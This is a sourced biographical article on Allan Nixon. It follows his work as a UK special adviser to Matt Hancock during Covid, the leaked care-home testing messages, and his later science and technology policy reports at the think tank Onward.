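# Allan Nixon: career in UK government, science policy and the think tank Onward

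## Who is Allan Nixon, and how did they enter politics?

Allan Nixon is a British policy professional who advised Conservative ministers between 2018 and 2022 and then moved into science and technology policy. They spent three of those years at the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), where they worked for Matt Hancock, the health secretary during the first part of the Covid-19 pandemic. They then worked at No. 10, the Prime Minister's office, and at the Home Office. From April 2023 Nixon led the science and technology work of the think tank Onward, and they later became chief of staff at Phoenix Court, a London venture capital group.

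Will Tanner, Martyn Rose and Neil O'Brien founded Onward, a centre-right think tank, in 2018. Onward says at the front of *Wired for Success* (Nixon, Dickinson and Bektimirova, 2023) that it believes in "mainstream conservatism" but belongs to no party. It was nonetheless very close to the Conservative government. Tanner, its first director, left to become deputy chief of staff to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, in November 2022, five months before Nixon joined Onward.

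Nixon studied law and international relations, and their job at DHSC was to handle MPs and legislation. By August 2023 they had moved into science policy and were publishing proposals on how UK central government should fund research, buy computing power and coordinate its technology regulators. Hancock, a connection from Nixon's earlier career, was one of several former ministers who endorsed *Wired for Success*.

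### The career dates and the records behind them

Most of the dates here come from the short career history that opens Nixon's (2023) witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The inquiry had asked them in April 2023 for a written account of their part in the handling of the pandemic. Nixon signed it under a statement of truth, so they could face legal proceedings for making a false claim in it without honestly believing it was true. This is the only source for the years up to 2022 that carries such a penalty.

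The statement is still a recollection, and it contains slips. The heading is dated 28 July 2023 and the signature 8 August. In one passage Nixon places MPs' complaints about testing by Public Health England in April to June 2022, when the government had already closed that agency; they almost certainly meant 2020. The career history also omits Nixon's jobs at the Home Office and at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, between leaving No. 10 in September 2022 and joining Onward, probably because the inquiry had asked only about January 2020 to February 2022.

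The official lists are useful because Nixon did not help compile them. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and the running of government, must report every year on the number and cost of special advisers, the political appointees who assist ministers. It also publishes their names, the minister each one serves and a pay band from 1 to 4. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers, 2018* (2018) lists Nixon in band 1. Its *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2019* (2019) and *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2020* (2020) list Nixon in band 2, as do its *Special adviser data releases* (2022), which are correct as of 30 June 2022.

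A list like this shows which minister an adviser worked for on one day, but not when the adviser started or left. The series also has a gap. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works, has pointed out that the government never published a report on the advisers who served under Liz Truss, Prime Minister in September and October 2022.

The evidence for that autumn comes from transparency returns, the quarterly lists of special advisers' gifts, hospitality and media meetings. Departments name even the advisers with nothing to declare, so a return is also a rough staff list. The Home Office named Nixon, with nothing to declare, in its returns for July to September 2022 (Home Office, 2022) and October to December 2022 (Home Office, 2023). DHSC (2022) had also named them for July to September 2021. None of these entries shows when in the quarter Nixon was at work.

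Employers' biographies deserve less trust, since the subject usually supplies the wording and nobody has to date it. Phoenix Court's undated staff page, *Allan Nixon*, repeats much of the author note in *Wired for Success* almost word for word, so their agreement adds very little. UKTN, a technology news outlet, used similar phrases in its notes to a podcast interview, but it also reported that Nixon joined Onward in April 2023. That date is consistent with Onward's published information about its former staff, which lists Matt Burnett as head of its science programme from March 2022 to 2023.

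The author note on Nixon's *Why DSIT's success is vital for British power* describes them as a director at Fujitsu. The government created DSIT, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in February 2023, so if the note dates from publication, Nixon was probably still at Fujitsu then. However, publishers do rewrite these notes. Onward's page for Nixon's *Sunak must make Whitehall fit for purpose*, an article about competing on artificial intelligence, now lists Nixon among the think tank's alumni, though they were very unlikely to have been one when the article came out.

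In the table below, "unknown" marks a date that none of these records supplies.

| Dates | Post | Source for the dates |
|---|---|---|
| January to April 2017 | Caseworker, Matt Hancock's constituency office | Nixon, witness statement |
| April 2017 to unknown (2018 at the latest) | Parliamentary researcher, same office | Nixon, witness statement, for the start |
| October 2018 to October 2021 | Parliamentary special adviser, DHSC | Nixon, witness statement; in post on the Cabinet Office list for 2018 and those for 2019 and 2020, and in the DHSC return for July to September 2021 |
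| October 2021 to about May 2022 | Political adviser, Conservative Party, working in No. 10 | Nixon, witness statement; the end is inferred from the start of the next post |
| May to September 2022 | Special adviser, No. 10 | Nixon, witness statement; in post on the Cabinet Office list for 30 June 2022 |
| Start and end unknown; in post during the second half of 2022 | Special adviser, Home Office | Home Office return for July to September 2022 and the next one, for October to December |
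| Start and end unknown; before April 2023 | Director of Strategic Collaboration, Fujitsu's Centre for Cognitive and Advanced Technologies | No dated source; the order of posts comes from the biography in Nixon and colleagues |
| April 2023 to unknown | Head of Science and Technology, Onward | UKTN for the start |
| Start unknown | Chief of Staff, Phoenix Court | Phoenix Court, undated |

The biographies do not quite match the dated records. According to the Fujitsu byline, Nixon was a special adviser "for four years". The witness statement and the returns show at most three years and nine months in such posts, with a job for the Conservative Party in between. Four years is about right only if that job counts too.

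Onward's biography also says Nixon advised the Prime Minister, whereas the Cabinet Office's list for June 2022 places them under Steve Barclay, a cabinet minister who was then Chief of Staff at No. 10. The biography may well be fair, because the list shows who formally appointed Nixon rather than whom they advised from day to day.

### What a special adviser is

Nearly everyone in a British ministry is a permanent civil servant, who is hired on merit, must be politically impartial and stays on when the government changes. A special adviser is a temporary civil servant whom a minister personally chooses to give political help that permanent officials may not give. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* counted 159 special advisers in March 2026, in a civil service of 557,635. In December 2018, two months after Nixon started, there were about 99 in full-time equivalents.

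The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires a minister to choose a special adviser personally and the Prime Minister to approve the choice. The minister does not have to hold an open competition. Under the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024), the Prime Minister must give approval in writing before the minister can promise anyone a job.

An adviser can lose the job just as quickly. By law the appointment must end, regardless of the adviser's performance, when the minister leaves the office for which they chose the adviser, or at the end of the day after a general election if that comes sooner. The minister is responsible for discipline, and the Prime Minister can end the employment at any time by withdrawing consent. Advisers who lose their job because their minister has left receive severance pay, which they must repay if another minister reappoints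 them.

This rule applied to Nixon in the summer of 2021, when Hancock resigned on 26 June. The Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2021* (2021), which lists advisers in post on 30 June, names no one under health and notes that the new secretary, Sajid Javid, was still appointing his advisers. Yet DHSC named Nixon in its return for the following quarter, and Nixon dates their own departure to October, so Javid probably took them on. According to the Institute for Government, a significant minority of special advisers have served more than one minister or department, in some cases because a new minister valued what a predecessor's adviser knew about the policy.

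Like permanent officials, special advisers must act with integrity and honesty, but they are exempt from the duties of objectivity and impartiality, according to the Institute for Government's *Special adviser appointments and the constitution*. They can put party-political passages into a speech, brief the party's MPs and, with the minister's authority, give journalists the minister's view. They can ask officials for papers and comment on their draft advice, but cannot suppress it. They also cannot authorise public spending, manage permanent civil servants or exercise a minister's legal powers.

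The core of Nixon's job as a special adviser at DHSC was to give political advice. When a bill is in trouble in the House of Commons, a permanent official can explain to the minister what each clause would do, but a special adviser can also say which of the party's own MPs are likely to rebel and what concession might win them over.

In 1997 the new Labour government allowed up to three special advisers in No. 10 to manage civil servants. Gordon Brown revoked this power in 2007, and the 2010 Act put the ban into law.

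The code also bars special advisers from taking a public part in political controversy, whether in speeches, articles or on social media, which helps explain why Nixon's policy writing dates from after Nixon left government. For one year after leaving, or two at senior grades, advisers must apply to their old department before taking a new job.

None of this applied to Nixon's work between October 2021 and May 2022. The Conservative Party employed them in those months, so they were not a civil servant, even though they were based in No. 10. They worked for Boris Johnson in his role as party leader rather than as Prime Minister.

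### Education and the years in Matt Hancock's office

Nixon graduated in law from the University of Dundee in 2014. They then moved to Japan and completed a master's degree in international relations at the International University of Japan in 2016. Onward's and Phoenix Court's biographies list the same two degrees without years, so the dates come only from the witness statement. Neither degree was in a science, and nothing in the record indicates a job in technology before Fujitsu.

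Back in the UK, Nixon became a caseworker in Hancock's constituency office in January 2017. Hancock was then the Conservative MP for West Suffolk and a junior minister responsible for digital policy. Nixon's statement gives the job title and starting month but not the duties. An MP's caseworker generally helps constituents with problems such as a late benefit payment, a stalled visa application or a dispute with the council over housing. The caseworker writes to the responsible body in the MP's name and follows up until it answers. It is often a first job in politics.

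Three months later, in April 2017, Nixon became a parliamentary researcher in the same office. Researchers usually write briefings before debates, draft speeches and answer letters about policy. If their MP has no government post, they also draft questions to ministers. Hancock was a minister and had civil servants to brief him on departmental matters, so his researcher's work probably focused more on the constituency and the party. Later biographies describe both of Nixon's jobs as work "in the UK Parliament", though in the statement he says the caseworker job was in a constituency office.

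Nixon had worked for Hancock for nearly two years without holding a government post, because MPs hire their own staff, who are not civil servants. After Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, he could choose Nixon as a special adviser if the Prime Minister, Theresa May, agreed. Nixon joined the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) in October 2018 as its parliamentary special adviser. By December, Hancock had three special advisers, and Nixon was the only one in the lowest pay band.

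## What did Nixon do as a special adviser in government?

Almost everything known about Nixon's work in government concerns DHSC, because Nixon had to describe that job for the Covid inquiry. Nixon later worked at No. 10 and the Home Office, but little is known about those posts beyond their titles and dates.

### The parliamentary job at the health department

Nixon's main task was to anticipate problems in Parliament. They followed DHSC's bills, worked out which parts MPs were likely to attack and advised Hancock on what the department could concede to pass them. They did the same for secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an existing Act.

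Much of the rest of the job was passing information between people. Nixon passed MPs' concerns about their constituencies to Hancock. When officials needed a decision, they sent Hancock written advice, known as a submission, which Nixon read first for anything that might cause difficulty in Parliament. Nixon also shared DHSC's plans with advisers in No. 10 and the Chief Whip's office, which has to get the party's MPs to vote with the government. Nixon checked ministers' speeches to Parliament, advised Hancock on the politics of public appointments and hospital building, and, early on, ran Hancock's Twitter account.

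Nixon rose from pay band 1 to band 2 in these years, grades that the Cabinet Office later labelled "Junior Special Adviser" and "Special Adviser". The general election of December 2019 legally ended every special adviser's appointment, so Hancock must have reappointed Nixon at DHSC, where he was back at work in early January 2020.

### The Coronavirus Bill

In early February 2020 DHSC held a meeting on what the government called the "reasonable worst-case scenario", in which the virus spread widely in the UK and killed many people. Those present discussed how councils would cope if they ran out of morgue space, and which new laws the government would need. Nixon recalls that the meeting did much to make them see how serious the virus was. The department then sped up its work on emergency legislation, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March.

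The bill took weeks to prepare and get through Parliament, a process that normally takes a department months or even years, and it took up much of Nixon's time in February and March. Ministers in several departments had to agree on its contents, and Nixon had to get their decisions on time. He went straight to the ministers' special advisers, for example at the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice, who could raise a problem with their minister at once. Such requests usually pass up and down the ranks of officials in each department.

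Nixon stresses that they decided nothing about the bill's content, which is credible because special advisers have no power to make such decisions. Still, someone who chases ministers for answers and picks out likely problems has some influence over which questions get attention first.

Speed also affected how Hancock's team kept records. Nixon rarely used email with Hancock. They talked in person or on WhatsApp, where one group was for Hancock's closest staff and another linked DHSC with No. 10. Nixon said that the principal private secretary who ran Hancock's office had made it clear that these groups were for quick discussion and that officials would record any formal instruction by government email. Hancock relied on much the same distinction when a newspaper published his messages in 2023.

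### Criticisms of the early response

Nixon is fairly critical of how the government organised itself in the first months. Nixon thinks other departments treated the virus in January and February as a public health matter for DHSC. Boris Johnson and Hancock often settled things quickly in one-to-one meetings rather than in Cabinet or its committees. Hancock's office received a flood of requests, mostly from No. 10. It was often unclear who had made them, and some contradicted others.

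In March the government set up ministerial groups for health, the economy and international matters. Nixon says these did not work very well, and that coordination only improved markedly in early summer, as the Covid-19 Operations committee (Covid-O) became better run and brought in more ministers.

Nixon recalls that by early or mid-March Dominic Cummings, then among Johnson's most senior special advisers, was leading a daily meeting in No. 10 that had begun as a way to coordinate communications. Nixon remembers an official saying that a charter flight would need a minister's approval, and Cummings replying that the official could go ahead on Cummings's authority. Special advisers have no such authority, so the official had good reason to raise the point. Cummings may have been relying on something Johnson had already agreed. Nixon could not remember exactly what the flight was for.

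Nixon had worked for Hancock since 2017, and few of these criticisms are directed at Hancock. Most concern No. 10, other departments and Public Health England, the agency responsible for testing at the start. Nixon recalls that the agency proposed giving travellers from China leaflets advising them to stay at home, and that Hancock overruled it because he wanted something firmer. Nixon does concede that communications at DHSC, Hancock's own department, had traditionally been reactive, and that the government's guidance should have been simpler. They also point out that the government had stockpiled protective equipment for a flu pandemic, not a coronavirus one.

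### Local restrictions, tiers and the deal on votes

MPs barely challenged Covid legislation at first. This changed as the government began to restrict particular areas in 2020, and Nixon's job became largely persuasion.

The government decided on local restrictions through a weekly process called the Local Action Committee. Officials first met to agree their recommendations, and Hancock then held a second meeting to decide. Nixon attended most of these second meetings and told Hancock what the local MPs thought. Afterwards, Nixon had to make sure those MPs heard the outcome, usually shortly before the public announcement. Nixon often rang MPs to go through the data and the reasons, and sometimes warned them that opposing a measure openly would make it less effective. Nixon also set up calls between health ministers and members of both Houses of Parliament, from all parties.

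Nixon says this effort mattered for public health because people were less likely to follow the rules where prominent local people contradicted the government. That is plausible, although he offers no data. The calls also helped the government avoid defeats and rebellions, as he acknowledges, so it is hard to tell how far they served public health and how far party management.

At first, each area had its own rules, and Nixon admits this caused a lot of confusion. The government later replaced these with a system that placed every area of England in one of a few tiers, each with standard rules. MPs then rang Nixon with concerns about the tier proposed for their constituency. When the government put legislation on the tiers to Parliament in late November 2020, Nixon was responsible for winning over as many MPs as possible. Nixon believes the tiers improved compliance somewhat, because local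 businesses and residents found it easier to understand which rules applied to them.

By then MPs were also unhappy about how the government made Covid rules. Ministers were using "made-affirmative" regulations, which take effect as soon as a minister signs them, before Parliament votes on them. Nixon helped to broker a deal between the government and backbenchers from several parties, in which the government agreed to hold a vote before such regulations came into force if they were nationally significant.

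This is probably the clearest case of Nixon's work changing how the government behaved, rather than helping it do something it had already decided to do. But the promise apparently did not cover purely local restrictions, which Nixon was spending a lot of time explaining to MPs. Nixon also claims only to have been "involved in brokering" the deal, so others may have done more.

### Misinformation and scientific advice

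Nixon joined DHSC's "rapid rebuttal group", made up of people who worked on the department's communications, because of their experience with social media. When a member came across a false or misleading claim online, DHSC would quickly publish a correction. Nixon also often contacted MPs privately when they had said something inaccurate, to correct it and put the government's case.

Nixon thinks the level of vaccine uptake showed that DHSC's communications worked. Uptake is weak evidence that the rebuttal group in particular was effective, because people had many reasons to accept a vaccine and DHSC was also using doctors and scientists to promote it. Nixon doesn't give an example of a claim the group corrected or say how many people saw a correction.

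Nixon says Hancock "did not turn to me for advice on science or data". Hancock went to others for that, and to Nixon for the views of MPs and peers. Nixon had no direct contact with the expert groups that modelled the epidemic and took no active part in developing tests, vaccines or treatments. Nixon saw the daily testing numbers when Hancock's office posted them in a WhatsApp group. When people wrote to Nixon about promising new kinds of test, Nixon passed their messages to the department and then chased officials for an answer.

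Nixon sat in on many of the meetings where Hancock dealt with such questions, often without speaking, but sometimes queried officials' advice or offered practical suggestions. Nixon recalls that in one meeting in the summer of 2020, the head of the Vaccine Taskforce presented plans to buy enough vaccine for half the population, and Hancock insisted on enough for everyone.

### The leaked messages about care home testing

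Nixon was named in the newspapers in March 2023, after leaving government. Hancock had given more than 100,000 WhatsApp messages to the journalist Isabel Oakeshott, who was ghostwriting his book *Pandemic Diaries*, and she passed them to the Daily Telegraph. One of the paper's first stories was about an exchange on 14 April 2020, the day before the government published its action plan for adult social care.

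IPSO's *19455-23 Hancock v The Daily Telegraph* (2024), the press regulator's ruling on Hancock's complaint about the story, gives the fullest account of that disputed exchange but withholds the aide's name. Forrest's *Matt Hancock* (2023), an article for the Independent, identified the aide as Nixon, as did Hancock's spokesman.

Hancock first told his advisers that Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, had reviewed the evidence and now recommended testing everyone entering a care home. Hancock called this "obviously a good positive step" and wanted it in the plan. At 6.23pm Nixon wrote that they had not been in the testing meeting and wanted to check what officials were telling them. The officials understood that Hancock wanted to keep the promise to test people arriving from hospital but drop the promise to test people arriving from the community, such as from their own homes.

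Twenty-five minutes later, Nixon sent an update saying the plan could describe testing people from the community as an ambition for the coming weeks, where care homes wanted it. Hancock replied that he "would rather leave it out" because the community commitment added nothing and "muddies the waters".

The Telegraph interpreted the messages as showing that Hancock had rejected Whitty's advice. Hancock's spokesman accused the paper of doctoring them. City AM's *Matt Hancock denies claims he ignored Covid care home testing advice* quotes the spokesman as saying that the Telegraph had cut "a key line from the texts by Allan Nixon", which read "I wasn't in testing mtg". He argued that the cut made it seem that Hancock had simply overruled the clinical advice, when he had in fact held a meeting and learned that the country could not yet test everyone. Sources at the Telegraph told the Independent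 that they were "baffled" by the charge, and the paper maintained that it had published the texts in full.

The spokesman seems to have been right that the article left out the line about the meeting. The passage IPSO reproduced from the article starts Nixon's message at "Just to check", whereas the Telegraph's later submission to the regulator includes the line. But the line proves little, because it shows only that there was a meeting and that Nixon missed it. Nixon was therefore passing on what officials had said, and had no first-hand knowledge of what Whitty had advised there.

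Emails from the same day are more useful, and they partly support both sides. At 6.49pm a DHSC official wrote that hospitals could start testing patients bound for care homes straight away, and that the department should aim to test people from the community as soon as capacity allowed. This supports Hancock's claim that the decision was due to practical limits. In Civil Service World's *Hancock denies ignoring Whitty's advice on Covid tests for care homes*, James Bethell, a health minister at the time, also blamed the shortage of tests.

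However, the official also wrote that it was "really important that we keep this aspiration in", and that Whitty had advised this too. Hancock had just said he would rather leave it out. The official said that fewer than 8,000 people a month entered care homes from the community. Hancock later told the Covid inquiry that around 35,000 tests were available by then, presumably per day. If so, testing these people would have used less than 1% of the available tests, and organising testing for care homes was probably the harder problem.

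The regulator rejected Hancock's complaint. It found that the Telegraph could fairly say he had rejected Whitty's advice, and that the article had set out the basis for this and mentioned the lack of testing capacity. Its committee had not seen Whitty's exact advice or the meeting minutes, so it judged the article's accuracy on the available evidence, and its ruling cannot settle everything that happened that day. Press Gazette reported that the story was shortlisted for scoop of the year at the 2023 British Journalism Awards.

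In its plan published on 15 April, the government promised to test everyone discharged from hospital into a care home and to "move to" testing people from the community. This was closer to the wording Nixon had relayed than to Hancock's preference for leaving the subject out. Guidance to test people from the community did not follow until 14 August.

An email of 14 April between Nixon, the DHSC official Rosamond Roughton and two ministers' private secretaries was also about testing care home residents (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *INQ000292604*, 2023). The inquiry put it in evidence in May 2025. Nixon's witness statement, which they signed about five months after the leak, does not discuss the exchange. It describes their part in policy as helping to carry out ministers' decisions. The messages fit that description because Nixon checked what Hancock wanted, reported an alternative and left the choice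 to him.

### From Hancock to Javid, and then to No. 10

No official list shows who Nixon served after Hancock resigned in June 2021, but Sajid Javid seems to have kept Hancock's whole team, at least for a time. The Cabinet Office listed two other special advisers under Hancock in December 2020, Emma Dean and Damon Poole, and both appear with Nixon in the return DHSC published for July to September 2021. Nixon's witness statement does not mention working for Javid.

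The DHSC (2022) gifts return for October to December 2021 lists six advisers, none of whom had anything to declare, and Nixon is not among them. This fits Nixon's own account of leaving in October to become a political adviser to the Conservative Party, based in No. 10. Government lists of special advisers do not cover party employees, so the evidence for this job is Nixon's account, which gives no details of the work.

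In May 2022 Nixon became a special adviser again, this time in No. 10. The Cabinet Office listed five advisers under Steve Barclay, Johnson's chief of staff, on 30 June, including Nixon and Emma Dean, who had worked together at DHSC. Nixon was in pay band 2, and the other four were in band 3 or above. More than 40 other advisers served Johnson directly.

Barclay left No. 10 to become health secretary on 5 July, five days after the date of that list, and his departure would have ended Nixon's appointment. Nixon reports staying in No. 10 until September, so another minister must have reappointed them, possibly Johnson himself. The Number 10 (2022) hospitality return for July to September does not help settle this, because it appears to list only advisers who had accepted hospitality.

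### The Home Office and the later biography

If Nixon was in No. 10 until September 2022, they probably moved to the Home Office that month, when Liz Truss replaced Johnson as Prime Minister, because the Home Office (2022) meetings return for July to September lists them. The Home Office (2023) return for October to December 2022 also lists them, but the Home Office (2023) return for January to March 2023 lists only five other advisers, so Nixon had probably left by the new year.

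None of these entries describes the work or names the minister Nixon served. The only source for which ministers he served is Phoenix Court's staff page, which describes him as a former "special advisor to the Prime Minister, the Security Minister, and the Health Secretary". The security minister is a junior minister at the Home Office, and Tom Tugendhat took the post in September 2022. Most junior ministers have no special adviser of their own, but the Cabinet Office listed one for the security minister in November 2019. The claim is therefore plausible, though no official record confirms it.

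The official lists fully support the part about the health secretary. Phoenix Court slightly overstates the role by adding that Nixon advised the health secretary "throughout the Covid-19 pandemic", because Nixon left DHSC four months before the end of the period the inquiry asked them about. The part about the Prime Minister does not match the June 2022 list, but it would be formally correct if Johnson reappointed Nixon after Barclay left that July.

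Phoenix Court also says Nixon held a variety of government roles "over 4 years". That is accurate for the period from October 2018 to the last Home Office return that names Nixon, but only if it includes the months with the Conservative Party.

Nixon's witness statement leaves out the Home Office. The inquiry's cut-off of February 2022 does not fully explain the omission, because he did include the No. 10 post that began after that date. Anyone who read only the statement would conclude that he left government in September 2022.

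## What has Nixon done in science and technology policy since leaving government?

Nixon's first job after government was as director of strategic collaboration at Fujitsu's Centre for Cognitive and Advanced Technologies, which they probably began around the start of 2023. The author note in Nixon and colleagues places this job between government and Onward. The Home Office still listed Nixon as an adviser for the last quarter of 2022, and they joined Onward in April 2023, so they spent at most seven months at Fujitsu.

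Fujitsu had announced the centre in June 2022, with an initial £22 million and a first base in its Manchester offices (Fujitsu, 2022). Keith Dear, a specialist in emerging technology, led it. The centre was meant to bring Japanese work on quantum computing, artificial intelligence (AI) and supercomputers to Britain, and to give Fujitsu closer ties with British researchers. According to Fujitsu's *The Centre for Cognitive and Advanced Technologies*, one of the centre's programmes looked for partners and funders. That programme fits Nixon's job title best, but neither document names Nixon or describes the job. Nixon's master's degree from a Japanese university was presumably useful.

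### Running Onward's science programme

At Onward, Nixon became head of science and technology and took over the Science Superpower programme from Matt Burnett. The programme was named after the government's stated aim of making the UK a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. The Wellcome Trust, the Perivoli Foundation and the Gates Foundation helped fund the work.

Nixon's small team had two senior researchers: Anna Dickinson, who had worked on health policy, and Anastasia Bektimirova, who had worked for the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union. A think tank can only persuade, so a large part of the job was getting politicians and journalists to notice the team's work. Nixon wrote *Reimagining statecraft for the global science race* for The Times and argued on ConservativeHome, a website read by Conservative Party members, that Rishi Sunak had to reform Whitehall if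 Britain was to compete on AI. They also gave interviews and wrote much of the programme's newsletter.

### *Wired for Success*

Onward (2023) published *Wired for Success* on 1 August 2023, when Nixon had worked there for at most four months. The report's title page lists Nixon first, followed by Dickinson and Bektimirova.

Sunak had created DSIT six months earlier by combining about 935 staff from the business department with 800 from the culture department. The paper called this a strong start and discussed the department's remaining obstacles under four principles: centrality, choices, coordination and consistency.

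They used "centrality" to mean that science should get money, speed and the Prime Minister's time. The government had promised that the National Science and Technology Council, a committee of senior ministers chaired by Sunak, would meet every month, but officials told the authors that it had met only a few times. Readers cannot check this, but a former special adviser is well placed to find it out.

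The government had not properly explained how it chose its five priority technologies (AI, quantum, engineering biology, semiconductors and telecoms). Coordination was weak because around a third of public research spending and responsibility for universities sat outside DSIT. On consistency, the paper counted 15 changes of science minister since 2006, with an average stay of about 1.2 years.

The boldest of the ten recommendations was to free DSIT from much of the Treasury's control over spending. A department that wants to start a large project normally writes a business case under the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for judging value for money. The case has five parts (strategic, economic, commercial, financial and management), each overseen by a different official who can ask for more information. David Willetts, a former science minister, had argued that this could take well over a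 year. One senior official told him that going from idea to implementation took more than two and a half years and 13 approvals.

Nixon and colleagues wanted the science secretary, not the Treasury, to give final approval to DSIT's major projects and to any "novel" spending. Agencies such as UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes most public research money, would get approval for one overall business case instead of one for each project. The government had already done this for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. They wanted specialists to judge value for money because the Treasury employed none in science or engineering in 2020, while the business department had nearly 1,000.

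The paper accepts that the Treasury stops ministers from spending too much, but it does not really explain who would do this at DSIT. The specialists would mostly work for the department or be on loan to it, and its own minister would make the final decision. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, the government's adviser on big projects, would still be involved but could not block anything. Another recommendation would let the science secretary approve or reject other departments' research spending, even though DSIT's own spending would no longer need outside approval.

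Their main example was a planned exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. The government had set aside £900 million for this and separate computing capacity for AI researchers. Nixon and colleagues expected the purchase to go through the standard process, which they said would add years to something that should take "months, if not weeks". They give no evidence for that estimate, and weeks seems unrealistic because even a department with no Treasury controls would have to compare suppliers, find a site and secure enough electricity. Their complaint about delay is still fair, because computer hardware goes out of date quickly.

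Fujitsu, Nixon's former employer, builds supercomputers, and the report thanks Keith Dear for evidence or feedback. The author note discloses Nixon's job at Fujitsu, and the report does not recommend a supplier.

The paper also called for the UK's total spending on research and development, public and private, to reach 3.5% of GDP by 2035. The official target was 2.4% by 2027, but the Office for National Statistics had changed how it measured research, and on the new method spending was already 2.9% to 3% in 2020. The proposed increase was therefore about half a percentage point, much less than the gap between 3.5% and the old target. The paper projected GDP of £2.8 trillion in 2035, so 3.5% would be roughly £100 billion a year. It called for most of the increase to come from companies but said little about how to persuade them to spend more.

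Several of the other recommendations were meant to speed up funding and planning decisions. One was an urgent review of delays in deciding on funding applications, which took the Medical Research Council an average of 230 days and the Economic and Social Research Council 76. Another was to put laboratories on the fast-track planning route for nationally significant infrastructure, because Oxford and Cambridge together were short of nearly two million square feet of lab space.

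The report has some careless numbers. Nixon and colleagues calculate that the UK was investing between a fifth and a sixth as much in semiconductors as the US and the EU, relative to the size of the economy, but a few lines later they describe its funding as "several orders of magnitude smaller". They also put the combined turnover of more than 21,000 university start-ups and spin-outs at just over £15 million a year, or about £700 each, when they almost certainly meant £15 billion.

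### How people received the report

The coverage was mostly favourable. Times Higher Education's *Commit to spending 3.5 per cent of GDP on research, UK urged* (2023) led with the spending target and the support of ten former ministers, and quoted three of them but no critics.

That support was not fully independent. Willetts and James Bethell both sat on the programme's steering committee, and Bethell was also a health minister while Nixon worked at DHSC. Dickinson worked for another of the ten, Nicola Blackwood, as head of strategy, and Matt Hancock was Nixon's former boss. Their support may well have been sincere, and Willetts had already made the argument about business cases himself. But their endorsements are weak evidence of what people who did not already know its authors thought of the report.

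Research Professional News' *This week* highlighted the Treasury proposal but wrongly said that agencies such as UKRI would approve the single business cases. The proposal was for each agency's case to receive a single approval.

The best objection came from New Statesman's *The Research Brief* (2023), which called Nixon the main author and was otherwise fairly sympathetic. It pointed out that many other ministries would want the same freedoms, including transport, where projects are notorious for delays, and health, where buildings and equipment had been underfunded for years. Nixon and colleagues argue that DSIT is a special case because it has to keep up with fast-moving technology. But one of their examples of the Treasury doing harm is the delay to HS2, a railway. If the Treasury's controls are bad for railways too, that is an argument for changing them across government, which Nixon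 and colleagues had deliberately avoided proposing.

The New Statesman also noted that Sebastian Payne, Onward's director, had promoted the report in the i newspaper under a headline saying that Dominic Cummings was right. Nixon's Covid inquiry statement, from around the same time, is less flattering to Cummings because it includes the story of the charter flight.

It is hard to show that the report changed government policy. The authors wanted DSIT to survive a change of government. The Labour leader, Keir Starmer, was reportedly undecided about keeping it at the time, but Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. However, keeping DSIT was not one of the report's ten recommendations, and Labour could easily have decided to do so without Onward.

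The Treasury proposal seems to have made little progress in its first months. In an interview about the March 2024 Budget, Nixon told UKTN that DSIT and the Treasury still needed to overhaul how they approved spending, especially on computing. In August 2024 Onward was still reporting a shortage of two million square feet of lab space in Oxford and Cambridge. If ministers later took up some of the other ideas, that would be weak evidence of Nixon's influence, because well-known scientists and former ministers had argued for many of them for years, as the paper acknowledges.

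### Which technologies should Britain back?

*Wired for Success* criticised the government for not making choices, but it made few choices between technologies itself. Nixon and Bektimirova took this up in seven posts on Britain's prospects in frontier technologies, published between 30 April and 31 May 2024 in the Onward programme's newsletter, *Science Superpower*. One was about "the frontier technology Britain should stop trying to lead in".

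The programme developed the same argument in *Future Frontiers*, which Onward published on 23 August 2024. Onward's summary does not name the authors, but it quotes Nixon, as head of science and technology, on what "we" had set out in the report. He was therefore at least its spokesperson and probably helped write it.

The report starts from the problem that the UK does 5% of the world's research and development but has only 2.6% of the output of industries that depend on it. Onward gives three reasons. Governments spread money too thinly, as when they divided £70 million for quantum technology among 38 projects, or less than £2 million each. They also spend too little on shared facilities, and slow regulators hold companies back. In the previous year, for example, the medicines regulator had assessed only 26% of clinical trial applications within 30 days, against a target of 98%.

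Onward proposed focusing on a niche within each technology. In quantum, it chose sensors and photonics, the technology of controlling light. In semiconductors, it chose chip design and "compound" chips, which use a combination of elements instead of silicon alone. In engineering biology, it chose work that combines biology with AI.

Onward recommended dropping telecoms as a priority and relying on international collaboration instead. British companies had spent less on telecoms research in 12 years than Samsung spent in 2023, and South Korea had produced nearly 50 times as many telecoms patents as the UK since 2020. This is the most useful recommendation in the report, because think tanks often ask governments to set priorities but rarely say which one to drop.

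The advice on AI is less convincing. Onward wanted Britain to build a niche in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These were hardly a niche in 2024, when they were one of the most expensive areas of technology and some of the world's richest companies were competing to build them. Onward also treated Britain's weak position as a reason to give up on telecoms but to invest in foundation models. Its best defence is that progress across AI depends on these models, so falling behind in them may do more harm.

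Onward also thought that the UK's AI Safety Institute was unlikely to lead in testing models for safety, and should concentrate on basic research and international standards. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has carried on testing models.

Nixon's part in the programme's other reports is harder to establish because Onward's *Science Programme* lists 11 reports without naming authors. Nixon signed the newsletter post of 21 August 2024 that introduced a report on why Oxford and Cambridge are so good at creating spin-outs, companies set up to sell university research. They also signed one in September about leading in new technologies at low cost to the public finances, but signing a post does not show that Nixon wrote the report.

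Onward also names Nixon as the contributor for *Igniting Innovation*, which the Conservative MP Andrew Griffith, a former science minister, quoted on X. Onward does not give Griffith's words or the date, and the quotation alone does not show that he planned to act on the report.

### The move to Phoenix Court

By late 2024 the programme was turning to who funds the growth of British technology companies. In October, Onward and the Tony Blair Institute, the former Labour Prime Minister's think tank, published *Capital Issues*, a report on how the City of London was failing UK technology. Nixon signed the post that introduced it. The UKTN interview had already covered pension fund reform and PISCES, a planned market for trading shares in private companies.

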